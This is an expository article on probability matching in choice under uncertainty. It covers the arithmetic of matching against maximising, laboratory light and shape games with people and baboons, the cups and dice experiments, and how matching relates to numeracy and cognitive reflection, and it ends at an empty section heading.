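# Probability matching and how people respond to base rates

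## What probability matching is and what it costs

Probability matching means choosing under uncertainty by picking each option as often as it turns out to be right. Psychologists have studied it since at least the early 1950s, mostly with simple guessing games, and economists took an interest because it conflicts with one of the least disputed principles of rational choice. The rule can also describe decisions about people. An employer is matching if they know that 60% of a group of applicants would do the job well and therefore hire 60% of the group.

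Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, describe a computer game in which either a green or a red light comes on in each trial, and the player earns a small sum for every correct prediction. Suppose green comes on at random in 70% of trials. That 70% is green's base rate. A base rate is the share of a group (here, trials) that has a given property. A player who predicts green on 70% of trials and red on the other 30% is probability matching. A player who predicts green every time is maximising, which means always choosing the option most likely to be right. A player who predicts green on, say, 85% of trials is overmatching, the term Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) use in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* for choosing the likelier option more often than matching implies, but not always.

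These terms describe only how often a player picks green, not how the player decides. One matcher may choose before each trial as if tossing a weighted coin, while another plans seven greens and three reds for every ten trials. Both can expect the same score as long as their guesses are unrelated to the order in which the lights come on.

### The size of the loss

Write p for the probability of the likelier colour. A matcher guesses that colour on a share p of trials and is right on a share p of those, which contributes p × p. The matcher guesses the other colour on a share 1 − p of trials and is right on a share 1 − p of those. Adding the two gives

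accuracy of matching = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.7 this is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. The maximiser is right whenever green comes on, so the maximiser's accuracy is simply p, or 70%. Subtracting one from the other and factoring gives the loss:

loss = p − p² − (1 − p)² = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

The matcher guesses the less likely colour on a share 1 − p of trials. Each of those guesses has a chance 1 − p of being right, compared with p for the other colour, so it lowers the chance of being right by 2p − 1. The overall loss in accuracy is the product of these two factors, (1 − p)(2p − 1). It is zero at p = 0.5, where both colours are equally likely, and at p = 1, where the matcher never guesses the less likely colour. It reaches its maximum of 12.5 percentage points at p = 0.75, where the derivative, 3 − 4p, is zero. In the table, the accuracies at 70% are the published ones and the rest are calculated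 from the two formulas.

| Probability of the likelier colour | Maximising | Matching | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

As a fraction of what a maximiser would earn, the matcher's loss is largest at a slightly lower probability, about 71%, where it reaches about 17%. The 70–30 light is therefore very nearly the worst case by this measure.

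Overmatching reduces accuracy less than matching does. If a player picks green with frequency q, accuracy is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is a straight line in q. In the 70–30 game, a player who says green 85% of the time can expect to be right on 64% of trials, halfway between the matcher and the maximiser. The point where q equals p has no special status on that line, so earnings can't explain why people are drawn to matching rather than to any other frequency below 100%.

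Larocca and Panaccione (2020), in *Suboptimality of Probability Matching*, prove that matching falls short of the best strategy for any finite number of outcomes, not just two, and any finite number of repetitions. With several outcomes, the matcher's accuracy is the sum of the squared probabilities. Rubinstein (2002), in *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems*, used a deck of 100 cards with 36 green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown. By this calculation, someone who guesses colours in those proportions would be right about 27% of the time, against 36% for someone who always guesses green.

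Matching also requires more knowledge than maximising, because a matcher needs to know the actual percentage, while a maximiser, as Koehler and James point out, needs to know only which colour is more likely.

### Stochastic dominance, and when the verdict holds

Matching violates first-order stochastic dominance, which Quispe-Torreblanca, in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, treats as a core principle of rational decision-making. One lottery dominates another if, for every sum of money, it offers at least as good a chance of winning that sum or more, and for some sum a strictly better chance. In the light game, with a dollar for each correct answer, guessing green gives a 70% chance of winning the dollar and guessing red gives a 30% chance. Matchers guess red on three trials in ten, though anyone who prefers a dollar to nothing should guess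 green, whatever they feel about risk. Matching therefore can't be defended in the way people reasonably defend other choices with lower average returns, as a way to reduce risk.

Rubinstein makes the same point about a series of guesses. In his example, a player guesses the results of five spins of a roulette wheel with 60% red slots and 40% white, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Changing a white guess on the third spin to red raises the chance of winning that dollar from 0.4 to 0.6 and doesn't affect the other four dollars. The same is true of every white guess, so guessing red all five times dominates every other set of guesses.

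Mixing guesses does not reduce risk the way mixing shares does. A guess that wins with probability 0.7 and a guess that wins with probability 0.3 have the same variance, 0.21, so guessing seven greens and three reds is exactly as variable as guessing ten greens, and it wins less often on average. Mixing also does not help a player who cares only about a perfect score. The chance of getting all ten right is about 2.8% with ten greens and about 0.2% with any particular arrangement of seven greens and three reds (both calculated from the 70–30 probabilities).

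An option that is dominant in this sense can still turn out worse than the alternative. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen offered people a choice between two bets on a numbered ball from a bingo cage. In one version, the first bet paid $25 if the ball was numbered 1 to 15 and $5 otherwise, and the second bet paid the reverse. The first bet is stochastically dominant, but they note that it is never dominant state by state, because the second bet pays more if, for example, ball 18 comes out. Similarly, a maximiser guessing the light's colour knows beforehand that about thirty guesses in a hundred will be wrong and that red would have been right each of those times, but can't tell in advance which guesses those will be.

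All of this rests on conditions that the experimenter can build into a game and that ordinary life often lacks.

The trials must be independent. If the lights follow a pattern that is green 70% of the time, a player who works it out can be right every time while saying green on exactly 70% of trials. The probability must also stay fixed. If red may become likelier halfway through, the player should always choose whichever colour is currently likelier, rather than always green. The player's guesses must not affect which colour comes up. Finally, a correct red and a correct green must be worth the same. If a correct red paid more than 7/3 times as much as a correct green, the best strategy in the 70–30 game would be to say red every time. Unequal payments change how likely a colour must be before a player should choose it, but they give no reason to mix the two.

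### The same rule in hiring

The same analysis applies to hiring if the employer knows the base rate of good applicants in a group but has no information that distinguishes one applicant in the group from another. A matcher hires a share of the group's applicants equal to the base rate, so a plot of hiring rate against base rate is a diagonal line. A maximiser hires all of them if the base rate is above one half and none if it is below, so the plot is a single step.

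In a group of 100 applicants of whom 60% are good, the matcher hires 60, of whom on average 36 are good and 24 bad, and turns away 40, of whom 24 are good and 16 bad. That makes 52 correct decisions, whereas hiring everyone would have produced 60. If the base rate is 40%, the matcher hires 40 and is again right 52 times, while hiring no one would have been right 60 times. These counts are calculated from the base rates of two groups in an online hiring game. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) ran the game for *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* and found that people's unaided hiring mostly tracked the share of good applicants.

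Many firms could not follow the advice to hire everyone. The comparison assumes unlimited posts, so that each applicant is a separate yes-or-no decision. It also assumes that the employer has no interview, test or reference to go on. When the employer has such evidence, the relevant probability is the one for the individual applicant, based on both the base rate and the evidence.

The threshold of one half comes from treating a bad hire and a missed good applicant as equally costly mistakes. Suppose instead that a bad hire costs B and a missed good applicant costs M. Hiring someone from the group costs (1 − b) × B on average, and turning that person away costs b × M. Hiring is the cheaper choice when

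b > B / (B + M)

McLaughlin and Spiess give a more general form of this threshold, for an employer who may know other things about the applicant. In their game, a participant could win a bonus if one decision, picked at random, was correct, so both errors were equally bad and the threshold was one half. If a bad hire is twice as bad as a missed good one, the threshold rises to two thirds, and the best policy for the 60% group changes from hiring everyone to hiring no one. If a bad hire is half as bad, the threshold falls to one third, and the best policy is to hire everyone even in the 40% group.

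A strict matcher ignores these costs. Whatever the base rate b, the matcher makes the two kinds of mistake equally often, each on a share b(1 − b) of applicants. In the 60% group that is 24 bad hires and 24 missed good applicants per hundred. If a missed good applicant costs 1 and a bad hire costs 2, the matcher's total cost is 72, against 60 for hiring nobody and 80 for hiring everybody (again by calculation). Matching always does better than the wrong constant policy and worse than the right one. The matching rule predicts that an employer's hiring rate will stay at the base rate when bad hires become more expensive, so an employer whose rate drops is doing something else.

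### The matching law and Thompson sampling

Probability matching is easily confused with two other ideas that have similar names. One is the matching law, from the study of animal learning. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated it in 1961, after an experiment with pigeons that could peck at either of two buttons for food. The law relates an animal's choices to the rewards it actually collects. If an animal gets two thirds of its food from one button, it makes two thirds of its pecks there. Guo and Hermundstad (2025) note in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* that this is equivalent to the same fraction of attempts succeeding at every option.

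Probability matching fails that test. Over 100 trials of the 70–30 light, a probability matcher guesses green 70 times and red 30 times, and can expect to win 49 of the green guesses and 9 of the red. Green then accounts for 70% of the guesses but about 84% of the wins, and the success rates are 70% for green and 30% for red. A maximiser always guesses green, so green accounts for all the guesses and all the wins, and the matching law holds exactly. Sakai and Fukai (2008) make the general point in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* that, when reward probabilities are fixed, maximising satisfies the matching law and probability matching does not.

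The matching law is most interesting where the light game's assumptions fail, particularly where taking from a source depletes it for a while. An animal that keeps returning to the same patch will find it empty more often, so it does better to spread its visits around. Guo and Hermundstad show that following the matching law is the best policy in a wide range of such environments if all the sources refill in the same way, but may not be if they refill in different ways. Researchers in that field also use the term "overmatching", but they mean a departure from the matching law, not saying green 85% of the time.

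Thompson sampling is harder to distinguish from probability matching, because statisticians and computer scientists sometimes call it by that name. William Thompson proposed it in a 1933 paper on testing two drugs when nobody yet knows which is better. Ortega and Braun (2013) summarise his proposal in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*. If the current evidence gives a probability P that the first drug is better, a share P of the next patients get that drug and the rest get the other. Some patients get what is probably the worse drug, but the trial does not abandon a good drug because of an early run of bad luck.

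Thompson sampling matches the probability that an action is the best one available, while the player in the light game matches the probability that an outcome will occur on a given trial. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, warn against confusing the two, and one of their examples shows how much they can differ. An agent has tried one action a thousand times with 600 successes, a second a thousand times with 400 successes, and a third only five times with 2 successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third actions have both succeeded 40% of the time, but the second is almost certainly not the best, so there is no reason to try it again, whereas the third has been tried so few times that it might be.

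In the light example, Thompson sampling and probability matching diverge as the player gains experience. After ten trials with seven greens, a player who began with no opinion (a uniform prior) should put the probability that green is the more likely colour at about 89%, and a Thompson sampler would say green with that probability. After a hundred trials with seventy greens, the probability is above 99.9%. By then the Thompson sampler says green almost every time, as a maximiser would, while the probability matcher still says red on three trials in ten.

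## Experiments on how often people match

Most of the evidence on probability matching comes from laboratory versions of the light game, some of which use shapes on a screen instead of lights. After each guess, participants see whether it was right. A session can last from about a hundred trials to nearly two thousand. The experimenter sets the probabilities, say at 70–30, and keeps them secret, so participants have to learn from the results which option is likelier. (In other experiments people know the probabilities from the start, and many still match.) The usual measure is the share of trials on which people choose the likelier option, preferably from late in the session, once they have had time to learn.

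### The early averages

The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys used a forerunner of this task in 1939. People watched two lights on a panel and, after one came on, guessed whether the other would follow. In one group it always did, and people soon expected it nearly every time. In another group it followed at random on half the trials, and people went on expecting it about half the time. These results fit both matching and maximising, because at rates of 100% and 50% matching gives as many correct guesses on average as maximising.

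In 1951, Grant, Hake and Hornseth tested four groups who saw a light come on at different rates, including 25% and 75%. By the end of training, each group expected the light about as often as it came on. A maximiser would have ended up always expecting it in the 75% group and never expecting it in the 25% group. Koehler and James place this study and Jacqueline Goodnow's 1955 study among the first to draw researchers' attention to matching.

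Similar averages turned up with other materials. In *Response probabilities in a verbal discrimination task with probabilistic reinforcement* (1969), forty people chose repeatedly between two words in a pair, one of which was correct on a random 70% of the pair's appearances. Four such pairs were mixed together, and each appeared 160 times. By the end, people chose the two words at rates close to 70% and 30%.

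Matching also fitted a simple theory of learning, which the psychologist William Estes developed in the 1950s. Suppose that whenever green comes on, a person's probability of guessing green moves a small fraction θ of the way towards 1, and whenever red comes on it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. Write q for the probability of guessing green on trial n and p for green's base rate. On average, then,

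qₙ₊₁ = (1 − θ)qₙ + θp

The average stops changing when q equals p, which is matching. With θ at 0.05 and a learner who starts at 50%, the average in the 70–30 game reaches about 68% after fifty trials and then levels off at 70% (calculated from the formula). If people learn this way, more training will never raise their average above matching. The theory also applies to each learner separately, so everyone in a group should end up hovering around 70%, which the early averages could not confirm.

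### What an average can hide

A group average of 70% does not mean that anyone in the group chose green 70% of the time. Imagine ten matchers playing the 70–30 light game, each saying green on 70% of trials. Now imagine a mixed group of ten in which four people always say green and six guess at random. The mixed group's average is

(4 × 100% + 6 × 50%) / 10 = 70%

although it contains no matchers at all.

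The groups' average scores do not distinguish them either, because accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of green guesses. The ten matchers are each right 58% of the time. In the mixed group, the maximisers are right 70% of the time and the guessers 50%, and the group's average is also 58%.

Averaging over time causes a similar problem. A learner who starts at 50% and climbs steadily to 90% averages 70% over the session, but is at the matching rate only briefly.

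Counting how often each person says green separates the two groups. Over 60 trials, a matcher says green about 42 times, and about 95% of matchers fall between 35 and 49 if each guess is independent of the others. The ten matchers' counts would therefore cluster around 42. In the mixed group, four people would say green all 60 times and the other six would mostly say it between 22 and 38 times, so hardly anyone would be near 42. (Both ranges are calculated from the binomial distribution.) Some individuals would still be hard to classify, since someone who says green 37 times could be either a matcher or a random guesser.

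The same problem arises with hiring as with lights. If 60% of applicants in a group are good and employers hire 60% of the group on average, each employer may be hiring 60%, or one employer in five may be hiring everyone while the rest toss a coin. If the base rate falls to 40% and that one employer in five switches to hiring no one, the average hiring rate also falls to 40%. The average can therefore match both base rates even if no individual employer is matching. Testing a third base rate would reveal the difference, because the mixed population would still hire 60% on average when 80% of applicants were good.

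Researchers have long disagreed about how much matching the average results show. Vulkan's (2000) survey for economists, *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, describes conflicting views on both what the term means and whether the data are valid. The psychologist Jessica Montag titled her 2021 review *Limited evidence for probability matching as a strategy in probability learning tasks*. Saldana and colleagues cite her review to support the claim that adults' behaviour in these tasks is very sensitive to the details of the task and how the experimenter frames it. If so, there may be no single rate of matching that holds across conditions.

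### Large payments, feedback and long training

In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) ran three experiments to test whether people would still match in a simple two-option task when given large payments, regular feedback and extensive training. In each experiment, a large proportion of participants came to maximise, meaning that they put all their choices on the better option. The payments, feedback and training all contributed. The researchers concluded that the results support rational choice theory, which in their view requires people to maximise eventually, not from the first trial.

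The feedback was unusually direct. Koehler and James report that after every 50 trials, participants saw the percentage of their predictions that had been right next to the percentage they could have got right with an "optimal strategy". In a 70–30 game, a matcher would typically have seen about 58% next to 70% after each block.

Shanks and colleagues counted someone as a strict maximiser if they chose the likelier option on at least 50 trials in a row. In the first experiment, which lasted 300 trials, 6 of 16 participants met that standard. In the second, which lasted 1,800, 8 of 12 did. Koehler and James interpret these numbers differently. They are struck by how hard people found it to arrive at such a simple strategy, despite hundreds of trials and repeated hints that a better one existed. Even in the longer experiment, a third of participants never met the standard. The two interpretations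 are compatible, because people can have difficulty finding the strategy and still adopt it eventually.

The samples are too small to show how much the longer training helped. If it made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 6 of 16 and 8 of 12 would still arise about a quarter of the time (Fisher's exact test).

The longer experiment also gave people more opportunities to qualify as strict maximisers. Those who qualified were certainly not matching throughout, because someone who chooses the likelier option 70% of the time has practically no chance of doing so 50 times running. But someone who chooses it 90% of the time, and never improves, has about a one in eight chance of such a run in 300 trials and about a three in five chance in 1,800 (again by calculation). Some of the eight may therefore have been steady overmatchers.

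### People and baboons on the same task

Saldana and colleagues classified people by their behaviour at the end of training, which avoids that difficulty. They also gave nearly the same task to Guinea baboons. They preregistered all four of their main experiments, publicly recording their designs and planned analyses in advance.

The human participants were American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. On each trial, a participant saw two or three coloured shapes and picked one with an arrow key. In the conditions relevant here, one shape won on 70% of trials. The other shape won on the remaining 30%, or, with three shapes, the other two won on 15% each. Participants received a flat $2 plus two cents for each correct choice. Over the 240 trials of the first experiment, a maximiser could expect a bonus of $3.36 and a matcher about $2.78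 (the second figure is calculated).

Earlier studies had found more matching when instructions emphasised the sequence as a whole, so Saldana and colleagues asked people only to choose the correct shape on each trial. Their counts of matching may therefore be lower than other instructions would have produced.

In the control conditions, every shape was equally likely to win, and people spread their choices about evenly. The rest of the results are from conditions in which one shape was more likely to win than the others.

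*Rational After All* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the first experiment, tracks people's average rate of choosing the better shape across blocks of 60 trials. In the first block, the rate was statistically indistinguishable from 70%, but from the second block onwards it was clearly higher. An experiment that stopped after one block would have seemed to show matching, even though the average was still rising.

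Saldana and colleagues classified individuals by their choices in the last 60 trials, allowing for chance variation. They counted people who chose the better shape at least 94% of the time as maximisers, those who chose it about 57% to 81% of the time as matchers, and those in between as overmatchers. With two shapes, the range for random choice was about 37% to 63%, which overlapped with the range for matching. They then repeated the experiment with new participants and twice as many trials.

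| Task | People | Maximising | Overmatching | Matching or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes, 240 trials | 20 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Two shapes, 480 trials | 39 | 13 | 8 | 18 (11 matching, 6 random, 1 unclear) |
| Three shapes, 240 trials | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 (matching) |
| Three shapes, 480 trials | 39 | 26 | 6 | 7 (2 matching, 5 random) |

On average, the 39 people who had two shapes and 480 trials chose the better shape on roughly 80% of the final trials, taking the middle of each range as typical. But a third of them were at or near 100% and six were choosing at random, so the average describes those people poorly.

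The eleven people counted as matchers made choices compatible with matching, but some of them probably weren't matchers, because sixty trials are too few to tell a matcher from a mild overmatcher. For example, someone whose true rate is 78% would land in the matching range about seven times in ten (calculated from the binomial distribution).

With three shapes, most people maximised. One possible reason is that matching reduces accuracy more when there are three. With probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, a matcher is right 53.5% of the time, 16.5 percentage points less often than a maximiser, compared with a gap of 12 points with two shapes (calculated from the probabilities). Another possible reason is that a wrong choice reveals the winning shape when there are only two, but leaves two candidates when there are three.

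The second experiment tested both possibilities. After a wrong choice, the program told participants which shape would have won, and they had to select it to collect their reward, which was now one cent. Everyone earned the same $2.40 whatever they chose, and a mistake only meant a little more time and an extra key press. The results hardly changed. Few people maximised with two shapes, but a clear majority did with three, so neither the money nor the missing information can explain the effect of the third shape. Saldana and colleagues attribute it to patterns being harder to search for among three shapes.

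For the remaining experiments, the researchers used baboons at a primate research centre in southern France. The baboons live in a group and can enter touch-screen booths whenever they like. A microchip in the forearm identifies each animal. Twenty baboons completed the standard version. A correct choice produced a pellet of dry wheat, and a wrong one produced a green screen and a three-second wait. Each baboon did 2,400 trials in every condition. Early on their choices looked like matching, but by the second block of 240 trials they had switched to maximising. In the final block all twenty were maximising, both in the condition with two shapes and in the one with three.

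Most of the baboons stopped maximising when a wrong choice no longer lost them their food. In this version, a mistake led straight to a second screen with only the winning shape on it. Only two of the thirteen baboons that completed it maximised. Most of the others tended to touch the same part of the screen whatever shape was there, which people did not do in either version. Because the shapes changed places, this nearly effortless routine made the baboons' choices of shape look random. Describing choices between the shapes as "random" may therefore miss what a person or animal is actually doing.

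Saldana and colleagues conclude that, among the primates they tested, only humans match, and only in the simplest task. Their experiments clearly support the limit to the simplest task, since only 3 of 59 people matched with three shapes. The difference between species is harder to interpret, because the baboons had five times as many trials per condition as people did in even the longer human experiment, went through all the conditions in turn, and worked for food, with a delay after each mistake.

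Saldana and colleagues allowed for the difference in training by comparing the first 480 trials of each species. People and baboons did about equally well with three shapes. With two, people chose the better shape less often than baboons did, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). People also improved more slowly with two shapes, and the evidence for this was stronger (p = 0.006). *Rational After All* had compared only the first 240 trials and found no reliable difference between the species, which it took as a sign of shared learning mechanisms. The contrast therefore depends mainly on later trials, in which baboons go on to maximise and many people do not.

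### How the mix of strategies shifts

With two options at 70–30 and a few hundred trials of practice, no single strategy describes most people. Across the two-shape groups in the table, 31% of people maximised, 24% overmatched and 46% either matched or chose at random. In the larger group, Saldana and colleagues separated matching from random choice and found that 28% of people made choices compatible with matching, slightly fewer than maximised. Shanks and colleagues found a similar proportion of strict maximisers (38%) after 300 trials, although they used a different definition.

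Longer training moves people towards maximising, but slowly. Doubling the session from 240 to 480 trials raised the share of maximisers in the two-shape task only from 25% to 33%. Saldana and colleagues found no significant improvement over the second half of the longer session, but the estimated trend was upwards and close to significant (p = 0.063), so their data do not rule out a gradual rise.

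Other evidence suggests that several hundred trials may not be enough. *Some Considerations in Probability Learning*, a 1967 report, found that people who believed the results followed a pattern matched at first, as Estes's theory predicts, but almost always chose the likelier option after about a thousand trials. People who clearly understood that the results were random maximised very quickly. Together with the 8 of 12 people who maximised at some point in the 1,800-trial experiment, this counts against the idea that learning stops at 70%. The 1967 results also show that the number of trials people need depends on what they believe about the task.

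Shanks and colleagues found that large payments contributed to maximising. According to the notes for Vecon Lab's *Probability Matching Experiment*, a University of Virginia program for running the task, some economists and psychologists find matching rare when correct guesses earn money. But Saldana and colleagues removed the financial penalty for mistakes and saw no change.

This is probably because there was little penalty to remove. In their first experiment, matching cost a participant about a quarter of a cent per trial (calculated from the payments). We can learn little about the effect of a large incentive from removing such a small one. But the result does show that people can come to maximise with almost nothing at stake, since most participants with three shapes did so even when their choices could not affect their pay.

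The number of options had the largest effect in these experiments. Going from two shapes to three doubled the share of maximisers, from 31% to 64%, and cut the share matching or choosing at random from 46% to 14%. The share of overmatchers barely moved, at 24% and 22%. (All of these pool the shorter and longer sessions.)

More options do not always produce more maximising, though. In *Learning predictive statistics from temporal sequences*, people predicted the next symbol in a series that used four symbols. When each symbol had a fixed probability regardless of what came before, people's choices were closer to matching than to maximising. They shifted towards maximising when the probabilities depended on the preceding symbols. If only the number of options mattered, people should have maximised in the fixed-probability version at least as much as they did with three shapes, so the increase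 from 31% to 64% may not carry over to tasks of a different design.

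## Matching as a first intuition

People who learn the odds from experience may match only because they are still learning. But many people also match when they know the odds before their first guess. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, explain this with an idea they call expectation matching.

Suppose a person learns that a die has seven green faces and three red ones, and has to guess the results of ten rolls. The expected count, seven greens and three reds, comes to mind with almost no effort. It would be a good answer if the question were how many greens to expect, but the person uses it as a plan and guesses green seven times and red three times. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, which means answering a hard question (how often should I guess green?) by answering an easier one (how often will green come up?). Maximising doesn't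 come to mind in the same way, because the person has to doubt the first plan and then think of a better one.

On this view, most matchers match because maximising never occurred to them. If so, people should maximise more when someone mentions the strategy to them, and match less when something stops them from thinking of the ten rolls as a batch.

### The cups task

In 2010, Koehler and James devised a task that did not require people to learn or remember past outcomes. They set out ten pairs of upturned cups, each with one green cup and one red. For each pair, the experimenter had rolled a ten-sided die with seven faces of one colour (say green) and three of the other, and hidden a dollar coin under the cup of the colour that came up. Participants knew this procedure. They marked one cup in each pair and could keep every coin they found, but nobody lifted a cup until they had made all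 ten guesses.

Of 84 students, 36 (43%) chose the likelier colour all ten times and 22 (26%) chose it seven times. Another 16 chose it six or eight times, five chose it nine times, and five chose it five times or fewer.

The cluster at exactly seven suggests that people were following a plan. Of those with six, seven or eight greens, 58% had exactly seven. If they had decided on each pair as if tossing a weighted coin, the share would have been only about 38% (calculated from the binomial distribution).

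Before the cups came up, participants read about one player who had chosen green ten times (the maximiser) and another who had chosen it seven times, and said which player could expect to earn more. Far more people named the maximiser than had maximised themselves. Of the 21 strict matchers who answered, 9 (43%) named the maximiser. In two earlier experiments by Koehler and James, people guessed the colours of marbles drawn from a bag. Afterwards, 39% of strict matchers in one experiment and 33% in the other ranked maximising above matching.

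They interpret these figures as a sign that many matchers recognise the better strategy once they see it. The figures are weak evidence for that, because people who were guessing would favour maximising about half the time. Maximisers were much surer of their answer, and only 2 of the 25 in the marble experiments later ranked matching higher.

A second cups experiment provides stronger evidence, because Koehler and James randomly assigned some people to compare the two strategies before playing. This "hint" did not reveal which strategy was better. Of the 80 people who received it, 53% chose the likelier colour all ten times, compared with 35% of the 78 who got no hint. Results were nearly the same whether the game paid 25 cents or a dollar per coin, although matching costs a player 30 cents on average in the first version and $1.20 in the second (calculated from the odds).

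### Ten games instead of one

In three experiments published in 2011, Koehler and James also tried to stop the expected count from coming to mind. In the first, one group predicted the outcome of the same game ten times, while the other predicted the outcomes of ten different games, such as drawing a ball from a bingo cage, spinning a wheel of fortune and rolling a die. Everyone knew that one outcome of each game had a 70% chance and the other 30%, so the best strategy was the same for both groups. The second experiment used only dice. One group predicted ten rolls of a single die, and the other predicted one roll of each of ten dice with different markings, such as hearts and flowers.

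In the third experiment, everyone predicted ten rolls of the same die, but each group first answered a different question. One group said how many times they expected each colour to come up in ten rolls. The other said which colour was more likely on any single roll.

| What people predicted | Strict matching | Strict maximising |
|---|---|---|
| One game, ten times | 38% | 44% |
| Ten different games | 3% | 70% |
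| One die, ten times | 18% | 56% |
| Ten different dice | 3% | 76% |
| One die, after a question about ten rolls | 61% | 20% |
| One die, after a question about a single roll | 38% | 48% |

Chance decided who was in which group, so the differences within each pair of rows are effects of the changes the researchers made. (The payments were imaginary, but people had maximised about as often in the cups task with real money.)

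The first two results have another possible explanation besides expectation matching. Matching is harder to carry out across ten different games, because the player has to tally likely and unlikely outcomes that go by different names. The third experiment avoids this problem, since both groups predicted the same rolls on the same kind of answer sheet. However, each question comes close to suggesting a strategy, and without a group that skipped the questions, we can't tell which of them changed people's behaviour. Even so, everyone who answered the single-roll question named the likelier colour, and 38% of them then matched exactly, so knowing which outcome is likelier on each roll is evidently not enough to make people always choose it.

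These results suggest that, in a run of similar decisions, people will match more when the cases look like repetitions of one case and less when each looks like a separate problem. Suppose an employer has a stack of applications from a group in which 60% are good, and nothing distinguishes one application from another. The employer then has a ready-made count of six in ten, but should be less likely to use it if the same applications arrived one at a time among different kinds of decisions. This prediction extrapolates from games of chance, but it is relevant to the hiring game introduced earlier, in which McLaughlin and Spiess showed people counts of good applicants.

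How people give their answers may also matter. In later online experiments, researchers asked people to advise a contestant in a game much like the cups task. When participants clicked on a cup in each pair, 43% roughly matched and 45% roughly maximised. When a different group typed in how many cups of each colour to choose, 62% matched and 19% maximised. Unmotivated people in the first experiment may explain part of the difference, since clicking straight down one column would have made them look like maximisers.

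The second marble experiment showed a similar pattern. Koehler and James told some people the number of marbles of each colour and asked them how many times they would guess each colour. Of the about thirty people in that condition, 24 matched exactly, compared with only three in the condition where people both saw the marbles and made their guesses one by one. But the average guesses did not differ reliably between conditions, so the format may mainly affect how precisely people match.

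### Hints and feedback over longer runs

Ten guesses are too few to show whether a hint has a lasting effect. Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012), in *Probability matching in risky choice*, tested this with longer runs of a die game in which one colour covered seven of the ten faces. About half of the participants compared matching and maximising beforehand and, independently of that, about half saw the result of each roll after guessing. Everyone already knew the odds and the die was fair, so the results of the rolls gave no information that should have changed their guesses.

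In the first experiment, 123 students guessed 50 rolls of a real die for ten cents per correct guess. Those given the hint chose the likelier colour 8.3 times in ten on average, compared with 7.9 for the others. Seeing the results had no reliable effect. In the second experiment, 100 students guessed 300 rolls on a computer. Over the first 50 rolls, people with the hint chose the likelier colour 83% of the time and people without it 77%. By the last 50, the hint no longer had a detectable effect, but people who saw the results chose the likelier colour 87% of the time, compared with 78% for those who did not.

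The hint therefore helped early on, while the feedback helped later. The feedback may have taken longer because people thought of maximising themselves only after disappointing results. But it also helped participants who had named maximising as the better strategy before the first roll, so it must do more than suggest the idea. Koehler and James propose that rewards gradually reinforce the guess that is correct more often. Someone who intends to match may then choose the likelier colour more and more often without changing their mind about the best strategy.

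James found support for this distinction in her 2017 doctoral thesis, *The Differential Influence of Strategy Selection and Implementation on Probability Matching*. Feedback led people to choose the likelier outcome more often, but her experiments suggest that it changed how they carried out their strategy, not which strategy they chose. If so, a player who picks green 85% of the time may be overmatching while intending to match.

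In 2007, Kogler and Kühberger tried encouraging some people to think harder about a version of Rubinstein's card-guessing problem. They told one group that the task was like a lottery. They told another that it was a test of statistical competence, and advised them to take their time and reconsider their first answers. Koehler and James report that 43% of the second group maximised, compared with 15% of the first. This fits the idea that maximising takes deliberation, though the word "statistical" may have helped as much as the extra thought.

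### Reflection, numeracy and speed

The remaining support comes from comparisons between people who already differ, so it can't establish causes in the way the experiments above can.

After the cups task, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Koehler and James found a correlation of 0.40 between test scores and the number of times people chose the likelier colour. Only 2 of the 18 people who got every problem wrong had maximised strictly, compared with 17 of the 23 who got them all right. The relationship remained after Koehler and James allowed for how many mathematics courses people had taken or how good at mathematics they considered themselves.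 Newell and colleagues found weaker correlations of 0.33 and 0.23.

We'd expect this pattern if maximisers check their first ideas, but also if they are better at reasoning with numbers, since all three problems are mathematical and the controls for mathematical ability were crude.

Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, more directly. Their participants predicted six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green. In the first study, of 172 students, 57% predicted four reds and two greens in some order, and 20% maximised by predicting red every time. Of the more numerate half, 33% maximised, compared with 7% of the less numerate half. In the second study, of 376 students, 73% of the more numerate half and 23% of the less numerate half maximised. The correlation between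 numeracy and maximising was 0.35 in the first study and 0.53 in the second. In the first study, numeracy still predicted maximising after controlling for college admissions test scores, but those scores did not reliably improve the prediction once numeracy was included.

Decision times are harder to reconcile with the idea that people match quickly and maximise only after slower thought. If people have to override an impulse to match, maximisers should take longer. Corser and colleagues expected this, but in both studies people who maximised more tended to decide faster, with correlations between time and maximising of −0.33 and −0.23. On another problem, which required people to compare two proportions, those who took longer did better.

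The times are consistent with expectation matching, because they include both choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Someone who maximises can decide on red once and repeat it six times, while a matcher has to decide where to put the two greens. So a person could take a while to arrive at maximising and still finish first. The times are also consistent with the possibility Corser and colleagues favour, that some people may know the principle so well that maximising is their first thought and they have no impulse to correct.

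### Why people keep matching after they hear of a better strategy

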